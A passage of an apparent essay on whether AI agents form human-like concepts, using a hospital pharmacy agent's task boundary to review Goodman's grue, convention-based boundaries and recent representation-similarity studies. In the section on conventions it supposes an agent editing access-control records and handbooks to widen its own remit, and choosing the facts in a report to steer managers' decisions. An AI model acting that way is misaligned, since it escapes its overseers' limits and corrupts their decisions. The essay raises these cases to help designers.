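The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even a perfect record of past cases does not determine which category to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that he defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims differ about the color of an emerald first examined after *t*.

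Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on the language, in reply to the objection that "grue" is defined by a date and "green" is not. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", blue before *t* and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards, and so would need a date to define "green". The form of the two languages therefore gives no reason to prefer ours. A rule that prefers short descriptions doesn't give one either, because which description is shorter also depends on the language.

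The pharmacy's records have the same weakness. Suppose that in the records up to 31 December, a consignment is marked as inside exactly when it is on a shelf. These records also fit a category that contains shelved consignments recorded up to that date and consignments in vans recorded after it. An agent that had learned this category would start taking charge of consignments in vans on 1 January.

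Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in many earlier predictions, a property he called entrenchment. This describes what people do, but not what a machine with a different history would do. An agent that learned from human writing inherits our entrenched words, unlike an agent that learned only from stock tables.

Natural latents suggest a better answer. Any patch of an emerald shows that it is green, but no patch shows when someone first examined it, so green satisfies redundancy across the patches and grue does not. This works because cameras respond to wavelengths, not dates. If the agent's only sensor also responded to the date and reported "grue" or "bleen", grue would be the redundant property. Real instruments give a reason to prefer green where logic does not, but the answer then depends on the instruments.

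### Senses, resources and goals

An agent with a black-and-white camera might never form the concept *blue*, while an otherwise identical agent with a colour camera would. Few people would treat this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Agents that see the same things but differ in their resources or goals are harder cases for the hypothesis.

A critic of the hypothesis uses a game to separate these two influences. The board is a six-by-six grid, and the player can move a cursor and flip the square under it between black and white. The player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store 72 rules, one for each square in each colour, and needs no categories, while a program with little memory can manage with four rules if it has the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*.

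If the player instead scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle block of 16, the useful concepts become *rim* and *middle*. Each half of the board contains 10 rim squares and 8 middle squares, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is in the middle. Two players with the same eyesight and memory but different goals would probably form unrelated concepts.

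One reply is to put both players on the same board. Each player then has a reason to learn the other's categories, because the other keeps changing the squares. This setup is closer to the pharmacy, where staff move the boxes the agent is trying to track. Sensory differences can also matter less than they seem to. People who can neither see nor hear have learned to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face.

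Soto (2024) put the objection to Wentworth directly in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Pressure is a useful summary of a gas for someone who cares about the gas as a whole, but it seems useless to someone who cares only about the position of one particular molecule.

Wentworth answered that such a person has nothing better than the usual summaries. Because of chaos, no one can predict the molecule's later position without extremely precise measurements, so the usual summaries still contain everything an ordinary observer can know about it. Soto replied that this makes the summary depend on what the observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed.

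Wentworth is not worried because some goals favor general intelligence. If the players of a game learn the winning condition only near the end, they benefit from gathering resources, information and versatile tools in the meantime. An agent built for such situations would track many natural abstractions and could pick up others as needed. For instance, people cannot see infrared, but they built thermal cameras. An agent could in principle avoid these concepts by simulating the world particle by particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, so Wentworth expects nearly all highly capable systems to use them.

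The hypothesis then becomes a claim about an environment and agents that have similar access to it, limited computing power, and broad goals. Critics object that each added condition brings it closer to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts. That seems too harsh, since people, companies and general-purpose AI systems could meet all these conditions and still differ a great deal. But nobody in this exchange could say how quickly concepts change as goals change. Soto pointed out that if an AI acquired a strange goal during training and its concepts changed to suit that goal, its designers might have to check those concepts more often than is practical.

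Being able to learn a concept is also not enough for a boundary. A pharmacy agent might be able to form the concept *ward stock* at any time and still not be using it when it redirects a trolley. The hospital chooses the agent's sensors and tasks, so it can give the agent a reason to keep using the concept, for example by making it forecast ward shortages.

Yudkowsky expects a machine's concepts of the natural world to overlap with ours, and would not be surprised if the shared concepts included electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts that partly describe the thinker. For example, a machine might have no notion of effort, which would make it hard to give the machine a rule against needless effort.

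### Physics and human data

Wentworth points out in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that simple summaries of complicated systems must be fairly common, or science could not work as it does. Critics with a background in physics reply that even his favourite example, the gas, involves human choices. The entropy of a gas depends on counting its possible microscopic arrangements. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells of a size they choose before they can count them.

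This argument is stronger for entropy than for temperature. Changing the cell size adds a constant to the entropy of a fixed amount of gas but does not change its temperature. The critics also note that a gas of molecules and a box of light both have temperatures, though they have no microscopic ingredient in common. Temperature can still be a good summary of both, but an engineer could not find the concept in a model by looking for a particular ingredient.

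Theories at different scales may not fit together neatly either. The bright lines on the floor of a sunlit swimming pool form where light rays bunch together. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness there, while wave theory predicts fine fringes, and physicists need special methods to describe the region where one theory gives way to the other. Similarly, to show precisely how general relativity approaches Newton's theory, physicists rewrote Newton's theory in a geometric form that he never used. More data might therefore leave a learner with a patchwork of concepts instead of a single set. This matters more for the diamond maximiser than for a pharmacy, where shelves, vans and people all exist at the same scale.

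The most practical objection is that training data already reflects human senses and interests. Cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, microphones record the pitches that people can hear, and people decide what to photograph and write about. Researchers have found that independently trained networks resemble one another. This could be due to the structure of the world, or to the networks all having learned from records that people made of life at a human scale. A network trained only on simulations of protein folding or of the early universe might organise its knowledge around concepts with no everyday counterpart.

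Both explanations predict that an agent trained on human writing will have something like our concept of a pharmacy, which helps the hospital. Further training should preserve the concept if the world's structure produces it. But if human data produces it, the concept could drift once the agent learns mostly from its own logs, even if nobody makes a mistake.

### What a representation is about

Two agents might sort things the same way and still mean different things by their categories. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point about the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that large neural networks are becoming more alike because they all approximate one underlying reality. Supporters of the hypothesis compare which inputs different networks treat as similar, but Landau and Keren argue that such comparisons cannot show what a network's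 internal states are about.

These arguments rely on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state becomes active when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. It is unclear why the state represents dogs and is mistaken about horses, rather than representing the wider category of dogs and badly lit horses. We can't tell from correlation, because the state responds to both. The pharmacy's empty cartons raise the same puzzle. If the cartons fool both the agent and the pharmacist, the two will agree perfectly, but their agreement won't show whether the agent's concept covers only medicine or the cartons too.

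Goodman had found a related problem in the work of Rudolf Carnap, who tried to recover qualities such as colours purely from facts about which experiences resemble each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's method groups experiences that all resemble one another. It would therefore group three striped bars, one green and black, one black and red, and one red and green, because each pair shares a colour, even though no colour appears in all three. The method also misses green if green only ever appears alongside black.

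Many philosophers answer Fodor by appealing to function. On their view, a state represents whatever it must track for the behaviour it guides to succeed. Early versions of this view took functions from evolution, which leaves out machines. They also had trouble with Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact copy of a man that is created by accident in a lightning strike and so has no history. On Nicholas Shea's version, which Landau and Keren favour, Swampman's states have no settled content at first. They acquire it as he interacts with the world and gets feedback, and a machine's states can acquire content in the same way through training.

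On this account, what the agent's state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it and on what counted as success in training. If training rewarded the agent when patients got their medicine, the state probably represents medicine. If training rewarded it for matching the scanner, a carton with a barcode counted as a success, and the state represents whatever scans as stock. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing which components use a state and what it helps them do.

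The account also suggests that a boundary is most at risk just after a re-carving. The agent's new variables, much like Swampman, have no record of success and failure at that point, so their content would be least settled when engineers need to attach the boundary to them.

### Boundaries that exist by convention

A gas has a temperature whatever anyone believes about it, but a property line, the pharmacy's budget and a permission to sign for morphine exist only by convention. The soil is the same on both sides of a property line, and two ampoules can be physically identical even though a nurse is allowed to take only one of them. An agent could know every physical fact about the ampoules without knowing which one the nurse is allowed to take.

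Wentworth answers, as with the purchasing account, that a concept of this kind becomes natural once influential agents use it. An agent with no religion would have little reason to invent the concept of a kosher animal, but it would need the concept to predict what a kosher butcher orders.

The same thing can happen without agents. The typical DNA sequence of a tree species is a natural abstraction because many trees carry it and a moderate sample of them is enough to reveal it. If the earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, most of that tree's sequence would no longer predict anything else.

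Conventions also depend on having many copies. A property line leaves traces in the land registry, each owner's deed, the tax bills, the fence and the places where the neighbours stop mowing. Someone who has seen one of these can predict most of the others. A line that appeared only in one lost document would not help an agent predict anything, so the agent would have no reason to form a concept of it.

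Wentworth also distinguishes knowing that a summary exists from knowing what it contains. Long before anyone could read DNA, people worked out that something must carry the information that makes trees of one species alike. Similarly, the pharmacy agent might infer from signatures and refusals that the hospital has a rule about who may sign for morphine, without yet knowing whether the rule covers a temporary pharmacist. It could then ask about that.

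A convention can fix a task boundary as long as it leaves many records. Suppose five records show that vans are off limits to the agent: the written policy, the access-control system, the courier's contract, the staff handbook and the agent's own order templates. If each is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, an agent that goes by the majority will misread the rule about 0.9% of the time. This protects well against accidental errors, but an agent that can edit the access-control system, the handbook and the templates can make most of the records permit anything.

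The agent can have this effect without forging a record. It might redirect a van in an emergency, and grateful staff might start sending it their delivery questions. After a few months, the handbook would describe vans as part of the agent's job, and the courier would call the agent first. Anyone who then studied the hospital would correctly conclude that convention puts vans inside the boundary.

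Physical concepts don't have this weakness. An agent that warms a refrigerator changes its temperature but not the concept of temperature, whereas an agent that changes how people treat vans can change the boundary itself. Entrenchment has the same weakness, since an agent that writes most of the hospital's records also decides which categories those records make familiar.

The hospital could tie the boundary to a past event, such as what its managers authorised on 1 March. The agent could falsify the minutes of their meeting, but it could not change what they decided. The hospital should also keep copies of the minutes where the agent cannot reach them. The drawback is that the boundary would not reflect legitimate changes in practice until the managers made a new decision, much as airspace law had to be revised after aeroplanes came into use.

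New decisions bring the problem back, because the agent can influence them. If the managers added the vans after reading the agent's report on late deliveries, the minutes would look the same whether they had used their own judgement or the agent had chosen the facts in the report to get that result.

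## Measurements of similarity between independently trained networks

Researchers can also measure whether separate learners organise the world in the same way. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers give the same inputs to two separately trained networks and compare their representations.

The usual measures of similarity between two networks compare relations among inputs, such as whether both networks place a photograph of an insulin vial nearer to one of a vaccine vial than to one of a bandage. The lists of numbers that the networks produce for an input cannot be compared number by number, because one network might use 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no particular connection with the tenth in the other.

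### Two ways to score similarity

Neighbour overlap is the share of nearest neighbours that two networks agree on. For each input i, find the k other inputs whose representations are closest to it in network A, and call this set N_A(i). Do the same in network B. With n inputs, the score is

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

It is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both networks and 0 if no input has any in common.

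Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the strength of the relations as well. Each network gives a table K whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their representations, which is large when the two lists are long and point the same way. Centring the table, written K̄, removes the effect of the average representation. Then

CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖),

where the top multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products, and each term below is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 when the centred tables are proportional.

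Suppose that two networks each represent six photographs by a single number:

| | Insulin | Vaccine | Bandage | Dressing | Morphine | Fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In both networks, insulin's nearest neighbour is the vaccine, the bandage's is the dressing, and morphine's is fentanyl. With k = 1, neighbour overlap is therefore 1. When each representation is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two rows, which is only 0.25 here. The networks group the products into the same pairs but arrange the pairs differently. A rule that refers to "whatever is 9 units from the morphine" would pick out the dressing in one network and the vaccine in the other.

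CKA can also be much higher than neighbour overlap. If four photographs are at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.1 in one network and at 0, 1.1, 2 and 3.1 in another, CKA is 0.997, but neighbour overlap is 0.5 because the second and third photographs have different nearest neighbours in the two networks. A boundary between these two photographs would separate the closest pair in the second network, but neither of the two closest pairs in the first.

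### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by proposing the hypothesis whose evidence Landau and Keren questioned. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which in this hypothesis correspond to images and texts.

Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision networks by how well they performed on a range of visual tasks, then measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The strong networks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. To compare vision with language, they gave Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether an image's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision networks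 more closely.

They argued that the networks converge because each task rules out some ways of organising inputs, so few remain for a network that has to perform many tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best one. They acknowledged that differences between sensors may limit the convergence.

These results describe the networks available in early 2024, and the scores between images and text were low even then. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) for the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, using the original 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10. They obtained a score of 0.135, which means that an average of 1.35 of each input's ten neighbours matched.

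### Similarity that arises by chance

Two networks with nothing in common still score above zero by chance. If network B's neighbours are in effect random choices from the other n − 1 inputs, each of network A's neighbours is among them with probability k/(n − 1). This chance level of neighbour overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, in the Wikipedia test and 1/5 for the six photographs with k = 1. It does not depend on the size of the networks.

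Chance CKA depends on network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that it grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width of the networks (how many numbers they use per input) and n is the number of inputs. Two unrelated columns of numbers will almost always have a small accidental correlation in a finite sample. Wide networks have many pairs of columns, and CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so they don't cancel out. In the Wikipedia test, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance raised CKA considerably more for the larger networks.

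Depth can also inflate similarity scores. A network processes an input in successive layers, each with its own representation, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Since larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, some of the rise in similarity with size could be an artefact of the measurement.

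Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption, compute the score again, and repeat this 200 times. The value that chance exceeds only 5% of the time becomes the threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

For example, an observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 would become 0.17. When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, the threshold is computed from the best score over all pairs in each shuffle, to account for comparing many pairs raising the best score by chance.

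Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, and measured the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the same inputs seemed to be neighbours in both networks, but not at matching distances. Gröger and colleagues called this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

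Their method assumes that inputs can be shuffled freely, and they caution that clustered inputs need restricted shuffles. This would matter in the hospital pharmacy, where a hundred images from one shelf camera are nearly identical. Shuffling them as if they were independent would set the chance level of similarity too low.

### Does the agreement extend to fine distinctions?

In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues tested whether neighbour overlap persists in a larger pool of inputs. They kept k = 10 and increased the pool from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched.

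When the pool of inputs is small, two networks may match an input to the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. Given a photograph of a car among a thousand miscellaneous pictures, both may match it to the only other car. Among millions of pictures, the vision network can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it, just as reasonably, to a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the pool, always taking the nearest 1%, the overlap remained stable. On 1,024 inputs, ten neighbours are about 1%, so the 2024 test had measured only whether two networks put an input in the same broad region.

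Incomplete captions do not seem to be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues generated longer descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Agreement between language models and vision networks improved as the descriptions grew to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision networks. Language models agreed closely with one another about how to order pictures within a category, and so did vision networks, so each kind made consistent fine distinctions that differed from the other's.

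The tendency for similarity to rise with ability also weakened. Among 55 language models, those stronger than the best in the 2024 study did not continue the trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they partly continued it on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. This doesn't rule out renewed convergence, because the vision networks in the comparison stayed the same while the language models improved.

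An AI agent's task boundary in a pharmacy often depends on fine distinctions. Two networks might agree at the coarse scale, and both place medicine trolleys and medicine shelves in the region "hospital storage", but group the trolleys differently within that region.

### Spanning trees and the choice of calibration

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that earlier comparisons had mixed up two differences between the measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them, so either difference could explain why their results disagree. The paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and scores two networks by the share of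 links their trees have in common.

Spanning-tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and rose with model size, much like neighbour overlap. Next, You and colleagues gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the networks, and varied how strict this penalty was. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's credit by 9%, local agreement kept 85.6% of its value. When the same difference reduced the credit by 61%, local agreement kept 39.2%. The growth with model size also faded as the penalty became stricter. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, even globally, but much less on the distances between them.

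*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) gives reasons to doubt both this conclusion and the one by Gröger and colleagues. It orders standards of agreement by strength. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on every set of neighbours and on the spanning tree. Neither of those last two implies the other. The Platonic hypothesis is that networks agree at the strongest level, but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, measures agreement near the weakest level.

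They also proved that a spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the six-photograph example, each network's tree has five links. Three join the two photographs in each pair and are the same in both networks. The other two join different pairs, and none of these match. Tree overlap is therefore 0.6, all of it from nearest-neighbour links. In real networks, Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but whether they match more in larger models is unsettled.

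Their criticism of the calibration is that when researchers shuffle and take the best score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if the real match is between other layers. The chance level of CKA for two layers is √(P_A P_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.05 for two layers of effective dimension 50 and 0.49 for two layers of effective dimension 500.

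The threshold can then grow faster than the score. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.36 against 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the order has reversed. Shi and colleagues measured the trend of CKA with model size, on a scale from −1 to 1, in four families of language models:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
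|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The reversal for LLaMA-1 is weak evidence by itself because that family has only three sizes. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a perfect trend would appear by chance at least one time in six. The trend survived across the much larger Pythia range, where the score grew faster than the threshold. The calibrated trend also kept its sign in all four families when Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

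The evidence doesn't settle the question either way, because the trend also depends on how researchers prepare the numbers before comparing them. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values and then rescaled each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled the vectors, the middle-layer trends for BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a similarity score reflects the test inputs as well as the networks, and that researchers have not agreed on what networks are supposed to converge towards.

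The vision and language networks in each pair disagree mostly about which things are closer together, so no single curve could convert one network's distances into the other's. Such a curve would work if the two networks ranked all the distances in the same order but stretched them differently. Shi and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to the vision–language pairs, and the curves explained only about 0.1% or less of the discrepancy beyond what simple rescaling and shifting explained.

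Shi and colleagues also studied why repeated training can give different distances. They trained many copies of a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input. With plain gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, none of 48 pairs of copies agreed on distances or neighbours within the chosen tolerance at any sample size. When the researchers added weight decay, a small penalty on large internal numbers, the copies agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more training examples.

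The theory held only partly for larger networks trained on small images. Contrary to its prediction, all 96 pairs of those networks still agreed on neighbours when trained without weight decay on 250,000 images. Neighbours may therefore be more dependable than distances if the hospital retrains its agent from scratch, but the training settings can affect both.

### World models trained on different vision systems

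Most of the comparisons above use networks that only process images or text, not the world models that an agent plans with. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) compares world models themselves. In each model, a fixed encoder turns a camera image into numbers, and a predictor learns to forecast the numbers for the next image, given the agent's action. The predictors all have the same design, but the encoders come from four families: DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet. The first three are transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part, while ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of an image from small areas.

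The models learned five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope. Li and colleagues used the model with the best overall planning results, which was built on the small version of DINOv2, as a reference. They measured the other models' neighbour overlap with it during training. The predictors that used SigLIP and MAE became more similar to the reference in most tasks. The ResNet predictor did not, and it had the lowest overlap in every task.

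The predictors usually overlapped less after one round of training than their encoders did, but their overlap often rose again by the tenth round, so they did not simply inherit this similarity from the encoders. Li and colleagues also replaced some layers of one trained predictor with layers from another, using a small adapter between them, and several of the combined models planned almost as well as the originals. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to push some models towards compatible internal states, which supports the natural abstraction hypothesis at least for models of similar design.

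In the maze, the ResNet model reached its goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than the models built on the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72% to 74%), even though its representation was the least similar. In the object-pushing task, however, it succeeded only 26% of the time, against 68% to 90% for the others, so it may just be a weaker model for which the maze was easy. Either way, a model could succeed at a task without sharing the reference model's neighbourhoods, and an agent with a different kind of camera system could manage the pharmacy well while grouping its contents differently.

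### Features shared across language models

Similarity scores do not name any concepts, so they don't help engineers locate "the pharmacy" inside an agent.

A sparse autoencoder is a network used to find concepts inside another network. It learns to rebuild the other network's internal numbers by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. People or other models can then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. But separately trained sparse autoencoders find mostly different features, even when they analyse the same network and differ only in their random starting points. Mismatched dictionaries are therefore poor evidence that two language models have different concepts.

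*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for several layers or several models. A feature that contributes about equally to two models counts as shared, and one that contributes to only one model counts as specific to it. According to *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a common training penalty for using too many features can make shared features look specific to one model. The opposite error is also possible, because training one dictionary to describe two models favors features that make them look alike.

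*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result. It trains one dictionary on four language models from different families, Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it. During training, the features used for a piece of text are sometimes selected from all four models jointly and sometimes from one model alone, with that selection applied to all four.

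The shared dictionary accounted for an average of 80.3% of the variation in the models' internal numbers, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries made separately for each model. Ognev and colleagues then let each model choose its features alone, so that agreement could not come from a joint choice. The features' activity was still 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as with separately trained dictionaries whose features were matched afterwards. A label written for a shared feature also generally fitted the other models.

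Part of the agreement comes from the training itself, which rewards using one model's features to rebuild another model's numbers. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these four models. That is weaker than showing that the models would have arrived at the same features on their own, but it may be enough for engineers who only need a workable translation.

Their method for adding a model could be useful for rebinding. They freeze the dictionary and its labels and train only a translator for the new model. If the hospital had labelled a feature "medicine in transit", it could attach the agent's next version to the same dictionary and look for that feature. However, the dictionary can describe the new version only in the old vocabulary. If the agent began to divide deliveries in a way that no existing feature captured, the distinction would end up in the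 variation that the dictionary doesn't explain. That was already about a fifth of the total in these small models, so a new concept could be hard to spot there.

### Typical cases, fringe cases and shared data

Agreement about neighbours supports agreement about typical cases, but two networks can agree about a typical case without sharing any neighbours. Suppose each network decides whether a consignment belongs to the pharmacy by a majority vote of the consignment's ten nearest neighbours. A box in the middle of the shelves will have ten shelved boxes as neighbours in both networks, so both will decide that it belongs to the pharmacy, even if the two sets of ten have no box in common.

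For a box on a ward trolley, by contrast, the ten neighbours in one network might be six shelved boxes and four boxes belonging to the ward, while in the other they might be four shelved boxes and six from the ward. The networks share eight of the ten neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8, far higher than any of the scores between images and text, but they reach opposite decisions about the box.

Like the error bound for natural latents, an average may not show where the disagreements fall. If the average overlap across the hospital's 100 consignments is 0.9, it might be 1.0 for the 75 clear ones and 0.6 for the 25 in vans and on trolleys. The hospital should therefore calculate the overlap separately for the disputed consignments, and compare the networks' decisions about those consignments as well as the consignments' neighbours. The published studies mostly use general collections of pictures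 and text, which contain few inputs chosen because their category was in doubt.

The measurements also don't show whether the agreement comes from the world or from human data. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement between image and language networks is to be expected because their internet data overlap. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours on sets of 256 to 16,384 images or captions. As the sets grew, the overlap hardly fell between copies of one Pythia model trained from different random starting points, but it fell to roughly 40% of its starting value between different vision networks and to about 9% between vision and language networks. The Pythia copies had the same design and were trained on the same text, so their agreement doesn't show whether a learner with different data would agree with them.

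Huh and colleagues cite an experiment that joined the early layers of a network trained on one photograph collection to the later layers of a network trained on another, with good results. This result is better evidence that the agreement doesn't depend on particular images, but people chose and photographed the contents of both collections. The same concern applies to the four language models with a shared dictionary and to the encoders in the world-model test.

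## Comparisons of human and machine concepts

Two networks can have matching concepts that differ from those of the people who wrote the boundary. The hospital states its rule in its pharmacists' words, so a more direct test is to give people and models the same task and compare their answers. Most studies that do this use everyday objects, some use abstract rules, and only a few use concepts like permission.

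### Categories and their typical members

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg added that membership is a matter of degree, so people are surer that a dress is clothing than that a sticking plaster is. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined the ratings from these studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models.

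Researchers used a standard clustering program to sort words into as many groups as people use, based on each model's internal numbers for each word. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context, and about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Broad human categories therefore seem fairly easy to learn from human writing.

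The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's numbers were to those of its category name, then checked whether the closer items were the ones people rated as more typical. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. BERT reached 0.38, but most models built to generate text, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best were worse at typicality.

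This matters for a conservative boundary because an agent that ranks examples differently from the pharmacists may treat a box in the returns tray as more central than a vial in the refrigerator. The evidence for such a mismatch is limited, though, because an example's closeness to the category name is a crude measure of what a model treats as typical. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

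Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information a grouping carries about each item to the spread of items within each group, and the models' groupings scored better than the human ones. But they measured spread in the models' own numerical representations of the items, and the clustering program that produced the models' groupings looks for groups with little spread. Human categories were therefore likely to score worse whatever the models had learned.

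Their most useful result for rebinding comes from 57 training snapshots of one model, OLMo-7B. The match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the best-matching layer moved from 29 to 23. The network's knowledge of categories such as birds and furniture did not change during this move, but an engineer who had attached a label to layer 29 would have been looking in the wrong layer. This is an example of the problem of unknown representation in a real network.

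### Choosing the odd one out

Another way to compare concepts is to show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. Given a syringe, a knitting needle and a thermometer, someone thinking of hospitals will choose the knitting needle, while someone thinking of sharp points will choose the thermometer. Each choice is evidence of which features matter to the person.

The largest collection of such choices, called THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgments of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). A random guess matches a person's choice a third of the time. Because people often disagree, even a perfect model of human similarity judgments could match only about 68% of choices, a limit that researchers call the noise ceiling.

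*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and twelve colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) collected the same kind of choices from models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. From each group's choices, the researchers derived 66 numbers for every object, so that objects people or models treated as similar had similar numbers. Many of the numbers had a recognisable meaning, such as how animal-related an object is or how fine its surface pattern is. The models' numbers corresponded closely to the human ones, and to activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models matched human choices better.

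Human and machine concepts can correspond strongly across 66 dimensions even though many individual choices differ. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from LLaMA3-70B, which learns from text alone, predicted human choices but fell short of the noise ceiling and diverged from human judgments on visual features.

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of a newer model family, Qwen3-VL, on 453,642 human choices kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of choices each model matched when it answered immediately, when it reasoned step by step first, and after the researchers trained it on human judgments.

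| Model size (parameters) | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After training on human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30 billion | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

Without training, the largest of the three models did worst when it answered immediately, scoring only about four points above chance, and best when it reasoned first. How well a model's concepts match ours can therefore depend on how it is using them at the time. A pharmacy agent might draw its task boundary where a pharmacist would when the agent is planning an order carefully, but draw it differently when reacting to an alarm.

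### Training a model towards human judgments

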